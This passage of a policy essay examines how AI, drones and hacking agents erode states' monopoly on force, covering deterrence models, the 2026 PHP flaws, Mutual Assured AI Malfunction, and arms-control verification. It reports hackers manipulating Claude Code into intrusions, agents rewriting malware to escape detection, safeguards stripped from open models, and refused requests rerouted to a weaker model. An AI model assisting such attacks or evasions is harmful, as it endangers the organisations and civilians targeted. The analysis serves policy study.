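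As defences against biological attacks, Toner lists screening of orders for synthetic DNA, vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers her lists as sketches. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the steps between knowing how to make a pathogen and having one. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

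Several of these measures are also controls, but on laboratory supplies instead of models. Controlling supplies is sensible because they are physical and nobody can download them. But Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a cure usually takes longer to develop than an outbreak takes to spread. A country can recover from a week without a website much more easily than from an epidemic, so the case for restricting models is stronger in biology than in hacking.

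Neither Toner nor Narayanan and Kapoor propose anything for drones, and Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want countries to make their own, but their general reasoning still applies. Defenders can jam drones or shoot them down, but attackers adapt. Dumbacher mentions fields in Ukraine strewn with fibre-optic cable, which lets an operator steer a drone without a radio link that defenders could jam.

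Shooting down most of the drones in a large attack may not be enough. If 20 drones fly at a power station and the defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 is only about 12 percent. The operator therefore also needs to be able to recover from a hit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large transformers can take years to replace, so a stock of spares would shorten the blackout. The spares would also help if hackers burned out the transformers.

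### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will probably fail. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller uses the two ideas to classify ways of protecting AI projects from attack. Hardening or hiding a facility is denial, and threatening retaliation is punishment. He adds a third approach, reassurance, which makes leaving the project alone more attractive than attacking it.

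A simple model shows when the threat of punishment fails to deter an attack. Suppose an attack costs *C* to mount and has a probability *p* of succeeding, which would gain the attacker *G*. The victim has a probability *a* of identifying the attacker and inflicting a loss *L*. The attack is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than *C* + *aL*.

Let *G* be 100, *C* be 5 and *p* be 50 percent, so the expected gain is 50.

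| Attacker | Chance of punishment (*a*) | Loss if punished (*L*) | Expected cost | Attacks if *p* is 50% (gain 50)? | Attacks if *p* is 20% (gain 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known state | 90% | 500 | 455 | No | No |
| An anonymous hacking group | 5% | 500 | 30 | Yes | No |
| A known group with little to lose | 90% | 20 | 23 | Yes | No |

Threatening an anonymous group with a harsher penalty helps only a little, because the group expects to escape punishment. A group with little to lose may welcome retaliation if it brings in recruits. Better defences discourage both, even when the defender does not know who they are. Identifying attackers is still useful for other reasons.

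Denial has limits too. Someone who values the attack at 1,000 would still try with a 20 percent chance of success, although most attempts would fail. Others will look for a weaker target. Software also makes it easy to try again, so defenders have to notice failed attempts and respond to them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind about 70 percent of the world's websites. According to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security company Calif used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in August 2026 to develop an attack that could seize control of computers running PHP. The attack used two related flaws. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that one of them arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as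 valid.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers already knew about the bug. AI seems mainly to have turned a problem that looked too hard to exploit into a working attack. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the foundation said progress on one flaw was slow because of a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus.

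A working group then spent about ten weeks preparing a fix in secret. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. On Tuesday 20 October, the flaws' official identification numbers began appearing on forums. Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack, and on Wednesday morning a software supplier, Chainguard, released packages that already contained the fix. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

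The PHP project brought its updates forward to that Wednesday. Website operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline while they prepared to install the updates. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

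Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the updates were released, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. The early attackers may have heard about the flaws or found them independently.

The known damage was small for a flaw in so much of the web. The security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described a more serious campaign by a suspected Chinese group, which broke into servers affiliated with the US government. The group used an AI-assisted attack to take full control of 25 servers (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). The PHP flaws alone did not give it full control of the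 firewall it was attacking, so it combined them with a flaw in Linux. No site running WordPress, a widely used publishing program, had been compromised by 30 October, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026).

The case supports Toner's idea of a buffer. Researchers with a frontier model found the attack first, and the ten weeks gave maintainers time to write a large repair that they could not have written in a day. The case also shows how denial works without a known enemy. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, notes that early reporting did not identify the attackers, but the update protected a server against all of them.

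It also shows that finding a flaw is only the first step in defending against it. The maintainers had known about the bug for two years, and word of it leaked before everyone was ready. About 22.6 million internet-facing systems were potentially vulnerable. If 99 percent of them had been updated, about 226,000 would still have been open to attack. On 19 November the project had to fix seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for the original bug (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

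We cannot tell from this case whether defenders generally win the race. The count of successful attacks may be low because the emergency work succeeded, because the attack was difficult, or because nobody has noticed some intrusions. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raises the possibility that the industry overreacted. PHP's maintainers could also send one repair to everybody, which is impossible when defending against a virus or a drone.

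### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Software updates and vaccine stockpiles would not protect a country from a rival that used AI to dominate it. For that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threat is to disable an AI project, and it is aimed at powerful states, chiefly the United States and China. They are most worried about a project that fully automates AI research and so produces superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The reasoning runs as follows:

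1. A state begins such a project. If it succeeds and keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have reason to stop it in either case.
2. The rivals spy on the project, for example by hacking its staff's phones and workplace messages.
3. If the project looks dangerous enough, they sabotage it secretly. Insiders might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often.
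4. If that does not work, they move to open cyber attacks on data centres or nearby power plants. After that could come physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.
5. The first state can foresee all this, so it does not try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to be stable because sabotage is much easier than protection. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM describes the situation the great powers are already in, so it needs no long treaty negotiations.

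MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, since sabotage deprives a state of the superintelligence it wanted, whereas mutual assured destruction relied on punishment. This difference makes MAIM's threats more believable, because a government would risk much less by corrupting a training run than by firing nuclear missiles.

The chapters in the RAND collection are about the AI race in general, but several of their arguments count against MAIM. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and so miscalculate. MAIM requires governments to judge what their rivals can do, so that they can decide when a rival's project has become intolerable. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so they could attack because they fear a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

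Hendrycks and colleagues respond that governments should make the situation clearer by spelling out which actions would provoke which response, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals do not attack centres that merely run consumer services. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a project was keeping to its declared limits. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. These ideas are reasonable, but they are arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense and face the same difficulties with inspection and secrecy.

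MAIM also depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to act, which is hard to combine with secret sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in attacks that look like ordinary faults, because such attacks cause less diplomatic trouble. Mueller argues that the victim of a covert attack cannot credibly threaten to punish the attacker if it cannot tell who was responsible. A victim that never notices the sabotage will not be deterred by it, and may restart the training run.

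James Fearon argues that AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike or block its retaliation. The attacker could not test such a strike under real conditions, and the opponent could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, and has less reason to bomb a rival's data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are hidden. They also argue that a state that loses control of its AI could endanger everyone without meaning to, a risk that would remain even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

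MAIM looks most useful as a warning to a government that is considering a secret rush for superintelligence. It would be a poor basis for routine relations between the two powers, because each would have to keep deciding, based on incomplete intelligence, whether to attack the other's most valuable companies.

The threat of sabotage offers even less protection against non-state actors. Fearon expects the greater danger from AI to come from individuals and groups that gain access to weapons of mass destruction. A group running a copied model on a few rented computers has no large data centre to sabotage. Against such groups, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on controls on chips and model weights. Those controls will weaken as dangerous capabilities get cheaper, and after that the main protection is the kind of defence that Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

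## How much of the state monopoly has been lost

Each of the four positions depends on how much of the means of force governments still control. An agreement between states covers most of the danger only if states have most of the dangerous weapons and software. Withholding advanced AI from non-state groups and individuals works only while they lack it. Pledges from armed groups and spending on defence matter more as capabilities spread.

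Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that states have lost part of their monopoly. Hundreds of armed groups have attacked with drones, and a few people using AI agents can run hacking campaigns that used to need a skilled team. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year. But governments still have the heaviest weapons, and most of the world's new AI chips have gone to one country.

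### Armed groups with drones

The broadest count comes from ACLED, an organisation that records violent events around the world. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) lists 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in at least one attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria. The list includes gangs, militias and drug cartels as well as insurgents. Because it counts any group with a single attack, it shows how widely drones have spread but not how much each group uses them.

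Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. An analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, in Daily Maverick's *Drones in Africa are a new frontier for armed groups* (2025), found that about nine armed groups in Africa had acquired military-grade drones by June 2025. Most of the groups on ACLED's list probably use something closer to a hobby quadcopter with a grenade attached.

Drone attacks are rising quickly from a low base. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Two groups based in Mali, JNIM (al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel) and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), carried out more than half of them. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and then 333, according to The Guardian. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41.

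JNIM shows how quickly an armed group can learn to use drones. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), it carried out its first armed drone strike in September 2023 and had completed more than a dozen coordinated drone operations by June 2025, in a campaign that reached Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo. It probably learned some of this from the FLA, an early adopter of drones that fought alongside JNIM and lost some members to it. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) attributes more than 100 cases of drone violence to JNIM in three years. That is hard to reconcile with ADF Magazine's figures, which imply only about 80 attacks by all African insurgents in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the two counts probably define an incident differently.

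Other groups have made slower progress. The Islamic State's West Africa Province used armed drones ten times between 2024 and early 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*. In one of those attacks, in January 2026, the group sent several armed drones at Nigerian troops who were raiding a hideout. Sometimes nobody can establish whether a group used a drone. When the Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport and airbase in Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 29 January 2026, some reports described drones carrying explosives and others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, notes that this would have been the branch's first use of drones in Niger.

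*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones from commercial components, using improvised production methods and open-source designs that they share through decentralised networks. Groups also teach each other across borders. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and the Islamic State in Somalia are working with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, to develop drones. Some groups get complete weapons from a government, and an agreement between states could still cut off that supply.

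Only states used to have armed drones. They have lost that monopoly, and no treaty or export rule is likely to restore it. But the loss mostly concerns small weapons that a person steers, so it is weak evidence about AI.

### Who does the aiming

None of these counts separates drones that a person flies from drones that navigate or choose targets on their own. This matters because the draft rules in Geneva cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

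Terminal guidance falls between full remote control and full autonomy. On current Ukrainian drones, the operator picks the target and locks onto it, and onboard software then flies the last few hundred metres. Jamming the video link at that stage no longer stops the drone. Because a person still chose the target, such a drone may fall outside the draft's description even though AI steers it at the end.

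There is little public evidence that armed groups have got this far. The analyst Lyammouri told Al Jazeera that armed groups in the Sahel use offline AI tools to help their drones avoid detection and jamming. Lyammouri said they also use AI to write press releases and training material, and that one of the programs is an open-source rival to ChatGPT from the French company Mistral. This is one person's account, and getting a drone past a jammer is a different task from recognising a target.

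The best-documented case of AI-written guidance for a weapon outside state hands comes from northern Yemen. Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that a weapons team there used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Separate copies of the AI wrote code, did research and checked one another's work. A guided rocket test apparently failed, and within hours the team asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic did not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that it was the Houthis.

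The Yemeni team already had rockets, a launch site and people able to launch them. AI made a real difference by replacing scarce software engineers, but it didn't supply the weapon. The Houthis also govern territory and have Iranian backing, so their experience is weak evidence of what a group with neither territory nor a state backer could do.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of this engineering AI can do. Its researchers asked several models to write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. Each launch began with the drone 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that an operator had already marked. Each trial had 12 launches, and between launches the model received the result and revised its code. The table gives hits as a share of all launches, including the early failures.

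| Model | Weights | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Same vehicle moving at road speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 80% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 5% | 0% |

When the vehicle's colours blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 percent of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. Real drones also break down in ways the simulation leaves out. The results suggest that in the summer of 2026 a group could not depend on an open-weight model to write its guidance software. They also suggest that this will change, since the best closed model could already do the easier versions of the task and open models have been following closely.

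Direction capability also includes finding the target before steering towards it, and the gap between open and closed models is sometimes smaller for this task. Anthropic gave models invented social media posts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones. An average case was 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours to read, while Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

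The models also guessed where photographs were taken. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 kilometres of the right place, while half of Kimi K3's were within 385 kilometres. The best human players of a similar online game manage about 151 kilometres. An error of 37 kilometres is too large for aiming a weapon, although Kimi K3 did place about one photograph in six within a kilometre. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests are weak evidence of whether a model could locate a battlefield target in near real time. They are more relevant to a group that wants to find and threaten a particular official or journalist. Officials and journalists have often been safe because searching through everything they post took too much work.

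### Hacking with AI agents

AI has had a larger effect on hacking, because software can carry out an entire cyber operation without anyone having to build or launch a physical weapon. In the first widely reported case, in September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked with "high confidence" to the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) puts the AI's share of the intrusion work at 80 to 90 percent. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

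Within a year, criminals and lone activists were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen. Anyone can now download a program that organises AI agents for this purpose.

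The most capable of the state-linked groups appears to be Russian, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting on an espionage group called Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. When security software detected one of its hacking tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until it escaped detection, which used to take attackers time and money. The group stole email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

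The criminal cases are better evidence about the state monopoly. Anthropic suspects that several of the people involved were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person's AI agents then did nearly all of the work of collecting sign-in credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attack went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

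Some of these criminals were careless. One exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and several of the access codes for running them. This supports Anthropic's claim that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. It also means that investigators can no longer treat a complex operation as a sign of government involvement. Deterrence by punishment becomes harder if anyone could be behind such an operation.

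These cases are limited evidence. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. Its estimate that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is a judgement, since nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison. The company also sees only what people do with its own models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within a few days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer cannot monitor a model for misuse when an attacker runs it on private computers.

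The criminals mostly committed theft and extortion. They took more than a terabyte of data from one company and gained access to records of tens of millions of airline passengers. These breaches are serious, but governments never had a monopoly on stealing records. The criminals came closest to physical force at an energy company, where they claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. States had a near-monopoly on cyberattacks that cause blackouts or wreck machinery, and none of these cases shows criminals carrying out such an attack.

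### How long closed models stay ahead

Open-weight models are now months behind the leading closed models, though how many months depends on the test. If they were years behind, a government could hope to control the most dangerous uses of AI by controlling a few companies.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of findings called *Open-weight models*. It gives open models' average lag behind closed ones, across many kinds of test, as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking skills alone, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had found a slightly smaller lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed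 models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks on company networks.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public data, but by eight to ten months on tests with private data. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking, CAISI found that it matched an Anthropic model from February but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models of the time.

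Even if the lag stays the same length, it can become more dangerous, because open models keep reaching abilities that worried governments a few months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and in July the US government was still limiting it to approved American users. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model could complete the hardest network. On this evidence, the restriction kept that level of hacking skill out of general circulation for about five months.

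The Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew a stronger conclusion on 20 November, after their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind", especially in cybersecurity. Their main evidence was the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. An American AI developer had found that Zhipu's model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

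The measurements only partly support the chairmen. Five months is less than six, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same kind of skill is six to seven months, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since the summer. The chairmen's more important argument is about what happens after release. They estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Other developers can also adapt and rename a downloaded model, then build it into products that do not disclose its origin. Governments may therefore be unable to find all the models derived from it, which would make them harder to remove than foreign-made radios on phone masts.

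The chairmen worry mostly about American dependence on China. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool use Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance and writing code. One of the chairmen's main recommendations is to build a competitive American alternative. This would reduce Beijing's influence over American business, but criminals could download an equally capable American model with open weights just as easily.

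The supply of open models could also shrink. The chairmen note that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the lag might grow quickly, because a few Chinese companies produce the leading open-weight models. Existing copies would remain in circulation.

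### How fast the price falls

Copying a published model is the cheapest way to get a capability. If no open model has the capability a group wants, the group would have to train its own, and how soon it could afford to do that depends on how fast training costs fall.

If a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. A group with a budget of *B* can afford it when *t* = ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*r*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability costs $100 million today and the group has $1 million, the group must wait 4.2 years if costs fall threefold each year, or 2 years if they fall tenfold.

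AISI's prices give a rough idea of the real rate. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, cost $6.12. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5, and falling at that pace for a year would make *r* about 15. On the long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and the cost of a run fell from about $85 to $46, a much slower rate of about 2.9. The table also includes Lamberth and Scharre's nine-month halving time for image recognition.

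| What became cheaper | Yearly factor (*r*) | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to classify images, 2012–2021 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Running a long simulated attack, 2025–2026 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Running short hacking tasks, 2026 | 15 | 1.7 |

The two newer rates each come from a single pair of models, and a different pair could give a very different rate. In AISI's results, on the tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which was released about five months earlier. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of about 9,000 in a year, which nobody should expect. Prices can also fall faster than developers' costs. The House chairmen found that leading Chinese developers were running at heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing.

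All of AISI's prices are for running a model. The cost of training one may fall at a different rate, though some evidence suggests it is falling too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, but calls this figure speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well after about one-eleventh as much computation. According to the House chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had also used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. A developer that learns from a finished model avoids some of the cost that another developer paid to make the original.

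Even at the fastest rate in the table, a group with $1 million would have to wait more than a year and a half to train a model that now costs $100 million. If the present lag holds, it could download an equivalent in about half a year. The price of training therefore matters less to armed groups and criminals than what a few companies decide to publish.

Once a model is public, using it for an attack can cost little. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best closed models from a year or less before. Its researchers later gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The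 Epoch Brief*, add that it failed to do the same with Google's Chrome. Almost any criminal can afford $1,000, so defence against attacks of this kind now depends on how quickly users receive the fix.

### What governments still hold

The hardware for frontier AI remains concentrated in two countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The computing capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Matching last year's model gets cheaper for an armed group, but the leading companies keep spending more on the next one, and the US and Chinese governments have legal power over most of those companies.

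This concentration supports agreements between states and controls on chips, but it matters most if the danger comes from those at the frontier. A company with twice as many chips can train a better model or run many more agents at once, while a criminal looking for one careless business may need only last year's model and a rented computer.

Government forces took part in 74 percent of the more than 185,000 violent events that ACLED recorded in 2025, the highest share since its coverage became global six years earlier. That figure needs some care because it includes rebel attacks on government soldiers. State forces committed 35 percent of the violence against civilians, up from 20 percent in 2020, while armed groups and mobs committed about two-thirds. Still, if AI and drones were pushing governments aside, the share of violence involving state forces would probably not be at a record high.

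Drones are also a small part of what makes armed groups dangerous. The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary force, killed more civilians in 2025 than any other non-state group. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed by the force in the first eleven months of the year, and lists executions, shelling and ethnic attacks among the group's methods. These take thousands of fighters, weapons and supplies. Software cannot feed a garrison or hold a town, and groups that can have usually been organising for years.

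Anthropic similarly notes that materials and manufacturing equipment remain an important constraint on weapons for now. The constraint is tightest for the weapons most central to the state monopoly, because no downloadable model supplies enriched uranium or a ballistic missile. It is looser for biological weapons, where the equipment is smaller and has many civilian uses. In one of Anthropic's cases, researchers with a state-backed grant were working for a military research institute and wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, and the researchers' software sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards. A private group could switch models in the same way.

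AI has also given governments new powers. Of the six weapons projects that Anthropic described, three were in China, two in Russia and only one in Yemen. According to Basu, the company also found Russian drones designed to select human targets without human approval, which goes further than anything it reported from Yemen. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to compile handbooks on the positions of American warships and personnel.

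Governments also have far more data for an AI model to analyse. Anthropic expects cheap analysis to help well-resourced organisations use information they already hold but have never had the staff to read. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that could collect calls and texts from 25 million phones, recognise people by their voices and produce a file on any number without a warrant. One person with an AI model could design such a system, but running it requires access to the country's phone networks, which a government can order phone companies to provide.

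## Whether verification can replace trust when there are many parties

Schelling and Halperin reasoned that two governments that distrust each other can still make an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. This worked fairly well for two superpowers counting missile silos. An agreement on AI might have to cover dozens of governments, hundreds of companies and thousands of buildings. Verifying it would mean more places to search, more secrets at risk and more false alarms.

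### Seeing too little and seeing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would gain from negotiating the same result without the heavy cost of arming. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but this leaves open why states hardly ever try to prove their honesty by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes.

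Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. Under a deal, the first state stays unarmed and the second gives it better terms in their disputes. In each period the first state can cheat by trying to arm, at a cost *k*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the second state still detects it with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, the second state always learns of it, because the first wants to use its new strength in bargaining.

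Let *G* be what the cheat would gain from being armed, compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be what the two sides save by avoiding arms spending or war, all of which the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the deal deters cheating if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the size of the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose *λ* is 20 percent, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. The watching state needs to detect at least 12.5 percent of failed attempts if being armed would bring a gain of 20, and at least 62.5 percent if the gain would be 40. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Nobody has to admit inspectors when satellites and spies are enough to meet it.

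When detecting cheating requires a state to open its territory to inspectors, an arms control deal must also meet a security requirement, which limits how much the inspectors can learn. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse them entry. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 62.5 percent chance of detection, but any access that raises the chance above 50 percent would expose too much. Then no inspection scheme will work, even though both sides would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a workable deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

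Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the latest inspection demands would pose to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

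Britain had a similar fear between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships, which foreign spies could count in the shipyards, but resisted inspections of its land and air forces. The minister in charge of the navy worried that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop relying on British protection.

Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in the Cold War, and the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other disputes also blocked agreements, so the problem did not cause all of that spending. Still, their finding shows that inspection cannot remove the need for trust altogether, because even when the inspecting state no longer has to take its rival's word, the inspected state has to trust the inspecting state not to exploit what it learns.

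### Telling weapons from civilian technology

The technology partly determines how much inspectors must see and how much else they will learn. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They rated how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and that closer look reveals more secrets if the technology is widely used.

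Their data set leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons. The last two rows of the table extend their ratings to AI.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | How widely used | Result for arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Easy | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check |
| Nuclear fuel production | Hard | Narrowly | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
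| Warships | Easy | Widely | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Hard | Widely | A ban without a verification system |
| Drones, since 2006 | Hard | Widely | No agreement |
| AI data centres | Large buildings are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | Widely | Limits on the amount of computing are easier to check than limits on its purpose |
| Model files | Very hard, because one file can serve both uses | Widely | Almost nothing to inspect |

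Nuclear technology is an encouraging case for verification. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need detailed access. Governments accepted such inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, and inspecting one reveals little about the army. Military uses of AI are just as hard to tell from civilian ones, but AI is not separate from other activity in this way, which is why Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about controlling it.

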